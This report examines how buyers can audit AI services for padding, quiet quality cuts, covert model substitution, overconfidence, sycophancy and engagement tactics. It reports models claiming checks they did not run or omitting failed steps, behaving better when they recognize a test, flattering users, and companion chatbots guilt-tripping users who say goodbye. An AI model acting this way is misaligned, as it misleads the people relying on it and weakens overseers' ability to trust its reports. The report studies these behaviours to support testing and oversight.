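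These results are for extreme lengthening, and the audit would probably miss ordinary padding. Suppose a model normally answers in 100 tokens, or in 500 when asked for more detail. A vendor that pads the short answer to 120 tokens collects 20% more for it, but the 500-token answer is still more than four times as long, so the question scores 0. The method also assumes the user can see all the output, so it doesn't cover hidden reasoning.

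Chen and colleagues then audited 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's GPT models, and 7 raised an alarm. They stress that this doesn't prove the services deliberately lengthened their responses, and the scores give further reason for caution. Six of the seven scored exactly 3, the lowest total that raises an alarm. All seven were among the 11 services offering newer models, while the four offering GPT-4o mini, an older model, scored 0. The newer models may respond less to a request for more detail. Auditing the same models bought directly from OpenAI would help test this explanation.

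### Less work for the same fee

Under a flat fee, the worry is undertreatment. A subscriber can run the same set of tasks every month and look for a fall in accuracy. A fall shows that the service got worse, but not whether the vendor made it worse deliberately or by mistake.

In August and September 2025, users complained about the quality of Claude's answers. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic blamed bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, and denied ever deliberately lowering quality because of demand. According to InfoQ (2025), the company later counted three bugs and attributed none of them to heavy load. One sent requests to the wrong place, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

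Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes, none of which affected customers who used its models directly through the API.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Error or policy | Effect on Anthropic's computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Policy | Probably lower |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn instead of once | March 26 to April 10 | Error | Unclear, since stored text was less reusable |
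| Word limits on the model's responses | April 16 to 20 | Policy, with an unexpected loss of quality | Probably lower |

The lower default comes closest to what the theory of flat fees predicts. Anthropic said it lowered the default because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. It also said that the lower level made usage limits last longer and that its tests had found only slightly worse results. These reasons are plausible, but a vendor that wanted to save on computing could give the same ones, so Anthropic's account can't show how much cost mattered.

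Anthropic announced the change inside the product, so this was not covert undertreatment. Claude Code users could also restore the higher level, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. However, Fortune (2026) reported that paying users of Anthropic's Cowork tool and desktop app could not change the default.

The deleted reasoning looks much more like a mistake. The deletion made Claude forgetful, and it also made Anthropic's servers reprocess text they would otherwise have stored, which the company believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. A vendor trying to save computing would be unlikely to choose this method.

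Customers noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. *Mystery solved* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, analyzed 6,852 files of her own Claude Code sessions. Fortune (2026) also reported that several users said they had canceled their subscriptions. Anthropic reversed the lower default after complaints and later reset all subscribers' usage limits. The threat of losing customers seems to have made Anthropic respond, but these were expert users who could see their code get worse.

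### Routers and substituted models

A vendor can also save money by sending a request to a cheaper model. ChatGPT has done this openly since August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each message. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber." A user who got a poor answer that day could not have told whether the router had malfunctioned or had chosen the fast model as designed.

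Anthropic discloses that it routes some work to weaker models for safety reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index to the weaker Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, weaker models produced about 4% of the output tokens. Buyers testing a routed service should record which model answered each task, if the vendor reports it, because an average over all tasks can hide poor results on the rerouted ones.

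Covert substitution is harder to detect, and some sellers appear to practice it. Chen and colleagues cite audits of commercial gateways, which resell access to other companies' models. The audits found undisclosed substitution and bills that were off by up to 62.8%. Another study they cite found deceptive claims about models among unofficial resellers, and traced 17 of these services to 187 academic papers. These cases all involve resellers, so they are weak evidence of what a developer does with its own models.

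Asking a model what it is is not a reliable way to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could name their family and developer but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A vendor can also instruct a model to claim a different identity.

Writing style is a better clue. In earlier work, a program trained on text samples could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family about 80% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues tried it on compressed versions of a model, which store its numbers less precisely to save memory, it did no better than guessing. If thousands of answers look the same, the compressed version may be only slightly worse on everyday questions, but a customer who received it still paid for the full version.

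Vendors can evade these tests by using the substitute for only some requests, or by recognizing well-known test questions and sending them to the real model. Newer methods address the first problem. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any normal settings. When a substitute handled 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model uses instead of the words it writes, and identified the substitute in all 630 pairs of models tested.

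If few vendors cheat, most of the vendors flagged by even a good audit can be honest. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 vendors use a substitute for 10% of requests, and an audit detects 69% of these cheats but also flags 6.9% of honest vendors. It would flag about 35 cheats and 66 honest vendors. Auditing the flagged vendors again with new questions would leave about 24 cheats and 5 honest vendors, provided the false alarms are due to chance and not to a lasting but legitimate feature of a vendor's system.

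## Checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A buyer who gets the advertised model at a suitable effort level still has to decide how much to trust its answer. Two chatbots may be right equally often, but if one tells the tenant flatly that the clause is unenforceable and the other adds that courts disagree, the second is more useful. The first answer is easier to act on, though, and a tenant who doesn't know the law may mistake its certainty for knowledge.

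A seller of advice gains from overstating its certainty if buyers choose confident advisers and seldom learn who was right. A tenant who asks about a lease, for example, may never learn whether the advice was right, since many disagreements about leases end without a ruling. Even buyers who do learn the outcomes have to check many answers. If an adviser claims to be 90% sure but is right 75% of the time, a buyer needs to check about 40 answers to detect the exaggeration reliably.

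### Confidence sells advice

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which people tried to sell their advice. In the first, advisers competed for customers. In the second, each adviser had an assigned customer. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition pushes sellers towards honest prices because buyers can compare price lists. Competition between advisers has the opposite effect, pushing them to sound surer, because buyers usually can't compare accuracy but can compare how sure each adviser sounds.

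The advisers in these experiments were people who chose how certain to sound, whereas an AI company influences its model's tone through training. The experiments can't show that any company does this to win customers. The evidence about customers is more direct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured people's confidence in AI answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. When the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

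The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence. People's estimates moved closer to the truth, narrowing what the researchers call the calibration gap. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, narrowing the discrimination gap (UC Irvine, 2025). The model's knowledge did not change, so a vendor can reduce misplaced trust without building a more accurate model.

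When a vendor charges per token, a long explanation can benefit it in two ways, by selling more tokens and by making the customer trust the answer more. Other pricing schemes also reward overconfidence. A subscriber who believes the first answer doesn't ask follow-up questions that cost the vendor money to answer. Under an outcome fee, a customer who believes the problem is solved closes the request. Flattery makes this worse when the customer already favors an answer.

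### Why training rewards guessing

A model can also learn to present guesses as facts without anyone intending it. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the real date is in autumn.

The paper traces such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The number of facts that appear only once in the text indicates how many similar facts don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts like these, a calibrated model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model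 should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Its expected score is

chance of being right − chance of being wrong × penalty for an error.

Suppose a model's guess has a 20% chance of being right, and a correct answer earns one point. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, more than the zero for "I don't know". With a one-point penalty, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to decline.

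| Penalty for an error | Expected score, 20% sure | Expected score, 80% sure | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t ÷ (1 − t). (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and would get a fifth of the rest right by guessing. One guesses on the remaining 30 questions, while the other leaves them blank. The model that guesses gets 76 right and 24 wrong, so it leads 76 to 70 if only correct answers count. If each wrong answer loses a point, it trails 52 to 70.

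Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below an answer with invented facts. They propose that the main benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers and a confidence threshold in each question's instructions. Separate tests for invented facts exist, but in their view these can't offset the many tests that reward guessing.

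Some researchers doubt that training can remove the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid inventing answers by using a database for a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use, but it shows that a system can lack an answer without bluffing.

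Models also seem to have information that would help them decline. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after later training. If that is typical, the vendor's later training removes some of the warning signs a customer could have used.

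People who rate answers during training may contribute to overconfidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. These raters resemble the customers in the advice experiments, although they don't pay for the answers.

None of these explanations requires a vendor that wants to mislead anyone. The benchmark explanation also suits OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors work, because it attributes the problem to tests that the whole industry uses. But the explanation is partly commercial, because high accuracy scores on benchmarks help companies win customers. That gives a company a reason to train a model that guesses, whatever its pricing.

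### Testing calibration

The buyer needs questions with known answers, preferably from its own work and not published anywhere the model could have learned them.

1. Put each question to the model in a new conversation. Ask for an answer and for the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the answer is right.
2. Grade the answers without looking at the stated chances.
3. Group the answers by stated chance, and compare the average chance in each group with the share that were right.

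The results might look like this for 500 questions (the numbers are invented).

| Average stated chance | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 246 | 82% | 13 points |
| 80% | 120 | 78 | 65% | 15 points |
| 60% | 80 | 44 | 55% | 5 points |

Overall, the model's stated confidence is 86% and its accuracy is 74%. The gap in the first group is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for 300 answers is about 4 points. In the last group the margin is about 11 points, so those answers may be well calibrated.

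The buyer should compare stated confidence with accuracy within groups of answers, because an overall average can hide errors in opposite directions. For example, a model might be too sure about hard questions and too doubtful about easy ones. Calibration alone isn't enough. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The buyer should also check that high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones.

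In the example, the model's stated chances of being right are useful even though they are too high. If the buyer has an expert review every answer with a stated chance below 90%, the expert checks 200 answers and finds 78 of the 132 errors. The other 54 errors are in answers at 90% or above, which nobody checks.

Customers rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage and instead judge from its wording, so the buyer should run a second test on ordinary answers. People who don't know the subject read each answer and estimate the chance that it is right. If their estimates average 90% and the model is right 74% of the time, the product inspires too much trust, whatever percentages it gives when asked. To test whether length alone increases trust, the buyer can show some readers a short explanation and others a long explanation of the same answer.

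### Testing whether the model declines to answer

To test whether a model declines to answer when it should, the buyer adds questions that nobody could answer from the material supplied, such as one about a clause missing from the lease. The buyer then counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Suppose one model gets 70 questions right and 24 wrong, and declines 6. Another gets 60 right and 2 wrong, and declines 38. The first guesses on 80% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly (24 out of 30), and the second on 5% (2 out of 40).

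Which model is better depends on the cost of a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth $1 and declining costs nothing, the second model is better whenever a wrong answer costs more than about 45 cents. A wrong answer to a medical or legal question could easily cost much more, while a wrong suggestion that the user will check anyway may cost close to nothing.

A model can also decline to answer too often. To check for this, the buyer can ask it for a best guess on each declined question that has an answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and more than half of these guesses are right, the model declined too often. This can also benefit a vendor that has a more expensive model to sell.

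Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a public test of this kind, AA-Omniscience, with factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model guessed on, out of those it could not answer correctly. The two OpenAI rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from Artificial Analysis' October article on Gemini 4 Carbon.

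| Model | Guessed when it lacked the answer | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | $20 |

These rates describe what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong. In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the test, 1%. However little a model knows, it can score that low by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

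The firm's Omniscience Index allows for this by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, a one-point penalty for each error. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and scored 43, one point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra. It must have got about 24% wrong, so it guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it couldn't answer. It still scored well because it got so many others right, but with a three-point penalty its score would fall to about −5.

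### What the spread implies about tariffs

Claude Opus 5.5 has the same token prices as the two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, but it guessed about 4.5 times as often as Carbon and 12.5 times as often as Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as Sol, yet their guessing rates differ by only 4 percentage points. Token prices therefore explain little of the variation in guessing.

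Google's own record supports the same conclusion. When the index was new, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high. Google charged by the token for that model too, so it reached Gemini 4's much lower hallucination rates without giving up per-token billing.

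This makes the tariff an unlikely main cause of guessing, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. All these vendors charge by the token, so if that raised every vendor's guessing rate by 5 points, comparing them wouldn't reveal it. List prices also don't show how much profit each vendor makes on an answer.

The comparison is also uncontrolled. The models differ in training, size and knowledge, and the questions that a more knowledgeable model can't answer tend to be harder. The firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and published the results about three weeks apart. To isolate the effect of pricing, a buyer has to compare the same model under two pricing plans, as with output length, and count wrong answers and refusals as well as tokens.

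### Testing whether the model reports failed steps

An agent can overstate its success by reporting a job as finished when a step failed. The buyer can test for this by making a step fail on purpose.

1. Choose jobs that the agent normally completes, and remove one necessary thing from each, such as a file or access to web search.
2. Run each job several times in its broken form and several times intact.
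3. Read only the final report, as a busy customer would, and note whether it mentions the obstacle.
4. Check the log of the agent's actions to see whether it encountered the obstacle.

The log lets a reader distinguish an agent that hid a problem from one that never tried the step. The intact runs show whether the agent reports obstacles that don't exist.

OpenAI uses similar tests in its system cards, the documents in which AI companies report safety tests of a new model. In one test, GPT-6 Astra got a task that normally requires searching, but had no working search tool. At maximum effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this in its final message 10 times as often as Astra. In a set of coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work 4 times as often, for example by claiming actions or checks it had not carried out. OpenAI picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests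 without the instructions its products include to prevent it, so the ratios are more informative than the rates would be.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged Astra for minor misconduct in 13.6% of them and Sol in 19.5%. OpenAI counts overstated confidence and exaggerated success as minor misconduct, but the flags also cover other behavior, so the rates for exaggeration alone are probably lower.

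The next release partly reversed this progress. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that new instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Customers who use the models through other software may not have those instructions, so they should test their own set-up and consider adding similar instructions.

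One possible cause is pressure to be brief. OpenAI advertises both models as needing fewer output tokens, and a shorter report has less room for bad news. Artificial Analysis independently found that GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a test of questions about code because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor. But no one has shown that training for brevity caused either result. Per-token billing is a poor explanation, since OpenAI would have earned slightly more from a sentence about a missing file. The omission could still benefit OpenAI by making the job look complete.

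A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. In the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra. Buyers should use real past jobs with ordinary-looking faults. A model may recognize a test if, for example, the folder is called "test" and is missing exactly one file.

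### What vendors disclose

Vendors also express confidence in their products through the warnings they attach to answers and the results they publish. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of language-model answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

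This decline in disclaimers may not hurt patients, because models have become more accurate and readers soon ignore a standard warning that appears under every answer. Warnings help patients most when they appear on answers that are likely to be wrong. But if a vendor removes the general warning without adding specific ones, patients have even less reason to seek a second opinion. Counting disclaimers can't show whether vendors dropped them because the answers improved or because warnings put customers off.

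Benchmark tables give vendors more room to be selective. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but its own table listed Astra at 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, below Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. According to a note under the tables, each score is the maximum at any effort level, so a customer who uses a single level may not get all the advertised results.

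The hallucination figure on the same page changed twice in about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%, and a later copy lists 87.8% again.

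OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates. Some changes favored its rival, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test. An engineer at Snorkel AI, which works on benchmarks, said late changes before a launch are not unusual.

Outsiders can't check whether chance explains the difference between the hallucination rates. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 500 items, 4.2% is 21 errors and 2% is 10, a difference that chance might produce between two runs. With 5,000 items, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

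The benchmark seems to measure false claims about what the model can do, not false statements about the world. OpenAI says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%. Even two tests of factual answers can give very different rates for the same behavior. If a model answers 93% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives wrong answers to about 4% of all questions. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 4% while a critic cited the 59%. A buyer needs to know which questions either number counts before relying on it, especially in a legal complaint.

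Vendors do publish results that make them look bad, which is the best reply to the charge of selective disclosure. The GPT-6.2 system card reports the omitted obstacles. It also reports that OpenAI had to adjust the models after they became easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. The GPT-6 Astra launch page states that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the company also disclosed six cases of misbehavior by unreleased models, including hidden errors.

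These disclosures are damaging enough to the vendor to be some evidence of good faith, and few garages publish how often they miss a fault. But the vendor still chooses which tests to run and how much detail to give, and the tenant is unlikely to read a system card. A company buying an agent can use the card as a list of known weaknesses and test those first on its own jobs.

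## Checking whether a service is designed to prolong use

The tenant may spend twenty minutes on a question that needed two, even if every answer about the lease is correct and suitably hedged. The extra conversation is another form of overtreatment. It can come from an incomplete first answer, an offer to discuss something the tenant didn't ask about, or praise that makes the tenant want to keep talking.

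### Frequent visits and long visits

Whether a vendor gains from long visits or only from frequent ones depends on who pays. When advertisers pay for views or clicks, each further answer is another place to show an ad. Under a flat subscription, long visits only add to the vendor's costs. At the 10 cents assumed earlier for a long answer, 200 of them use up a $20 monthly fee. But a subscriber who loses the habit of using the service may cancel, so the most profitable subscriber comes back often enough to keep paying but asks for little.

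Serving free users also costs money. OpenAI lets them turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, which is consistent with ads helping to pay for each message. But an agreeable answer costs no more to generate than a critical one, so if agreement brings people back, a vendor can gain from it under any pricing plan.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

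For the April update, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, a new reward signal. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

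Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The results were good, as were those of most automated tests, but none of the automated tests that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong call.

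*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how usage figures entered into OpenAI's decision about a new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH. It draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure of success. Four employees said that users in an A/B test preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going.

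The distortion is well established, because OpenAI admits it and names a probable cause. The commercial motive is less certain. ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026, so ad revenue can't explain the decision, and OpenAI's explanation, that it trusted users' ratings too much, could be true without any commercial motive. But a company that releases whichever version brings the most people back can end up selecting for flattery without intending to. HH also included changes to memory and more recent information, so flattery may not be the only reason people returned.

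### Experiments on agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of agreement. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Roughly half got a version that took their side, and the rest got one that disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, and rated its answers 9% higher in quality. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

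The experiment in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured whether people said they would come back, not whether they did. The instructions for the disapproving version were also harsh, calling for the user's actions to be treated as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," so some participants may have disliked the scolding more than they liked the agreement. The researchers had no neutral version, and report that people often took neutral answers as approval. OpenAI's A/B test recorded actual returns but didn't isolate the effect of agreement. Together, the two results make it likely that agreement helps retention, but they don't show by how much.

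Cheng and colleagues also tested how readily 11 ordinary models agree with users. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them posts where the forum had decided that the poster was. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The forum's verdicts could be mistaken, though, and the models had to choose one of two verdicts. On general advice questions, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did. That figure excludes answers that took no clear side, which made up most of a typical model's answers.

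These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the concern remains. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report from November 2026. According to an internal OpenAI document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

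### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. A program posing as a user exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

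The paper reports manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. It found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The abstract gives an overall rate of 43%, but the average for the five apps with any manipulation is 37.4%. A later summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) gives the rate as "over one-third."

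The researchers then tested whether such replies work. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 people sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
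| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times sounds larger than it is because people sent almost no messages after a neutral reply. The most effective reply kept them for about 80 extra seconds. Curiosity and anger drove the extra messages, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment did. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave.

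The reply that held people longest did not measurably increase their intention to quit, so fear of losing customers would do little to discourage companies from using it. But the neutral reply in the second experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now," which may have annoyed some people and so hidden a small increase in intention to quit.

The apps had a financial reason to keep people talking, but the audit can't show that this caused the replies. The three apps with ads included those with the highest rates and the one with the lowest rate above zero, so ads alone don't explain the differences. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and some clinging replies may come from a character's description rather than from anything the company did.

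### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the main test of whether advertising changes a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21, 2026, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August.

OpenAI's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion rate may be a seasonal peak.

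ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so $2 billion a year in ad revenue is roughly 14 cents per user per month. This average includes people who never see ads, so users who do see them bring in more. ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, cost $8 per month in the United States when OpenAI introduced it there. A user who returns often enough to subscribe is therefore worth much more to OpenAI than the average user is in ad revenue, so OpenAI would have an incentive to retain users even without ads.

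OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads do not influence answers. The company planned to test labeled ads below answers on the free and Go plans and to keep ads off its more expensive plans. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and to show no ads near topics such as health and politics or to users it believes are under 18.

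The conversation influences the ads. According to OpenAI's help page on ads, the system uses the context and intent of the current conversation, and advertisers can pay per view or per click. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets the user's intent over several turns and runs the ad auctions.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust the answers of a model trained to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI's principles bar advertising from influencing answers, but outsiders can't inspect the training. The principles also cover the content of answers more clearly than the number of answers a user needs. A chatbot could recommend products impartially and still end every answer with an offer of more help, leading to another answer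 and another ad.

### Promises about time spent

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its advertising principles of January 2026 state, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

Neither statement rules out a target for how often people return. In the August statement, OpenAI says it tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, OpenAI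 had also aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was still approaching that number in July 2026.

A goal for the number of daily users doesn't break a promise about time spent, because a person who asks one question a day counts as much as one who stays for five hours. But the goal preserves the incentive that favored HH.

OpenAI has also made decisions that could drive users away. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold. OpenAI later let users choose friendlier personalities. In February 2026, it retired GPT-4o despite protests. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. The company therefore risked losing few users, and retiring an old model also saves money. These decisions don't settle whether the company keeps its promise, since outsiders can't see what its training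 rewards or how session lengths have changed.

### What users enjoy and what serves them

People return to flattering tools as well as useful ones, so a vendor can't tell from return rates which kind it has built. Ratings have the same problem. Some cases are still easy to judge. People who stayed after a service sent a manipulative message as they said goodbye were mostly trying to leave, so the extra time served them badly. Someone who asks for encouragement before an exam and knows it is only encouragement gets what they wanted.

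The disputed cases involve people who enjoy agreement and mistake it for an assessment. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the agreeing model as objective or honest. One test is whether the user would still value the answer after learning that the model would have told the other person they were right too. By that standard, a chatbot serves the tenant badly if it would also tell the landlord he was right.

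Some of GPT-4o's defenders would reject any such standard, because they valued the model's personality and wanted to choose for themselves. OpenAI's employees had a similar argument in 2020 about Replika, which then used the company's technology. Some thought Replika was risky, while others thought adults should be free to use it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users.

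Part of this dispute may be avoidable. Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the answers, and found that agreement changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, but a warm, humanlike style did not. A vendor could therefore offer the warmth that users miss without endorsing whatever they say.

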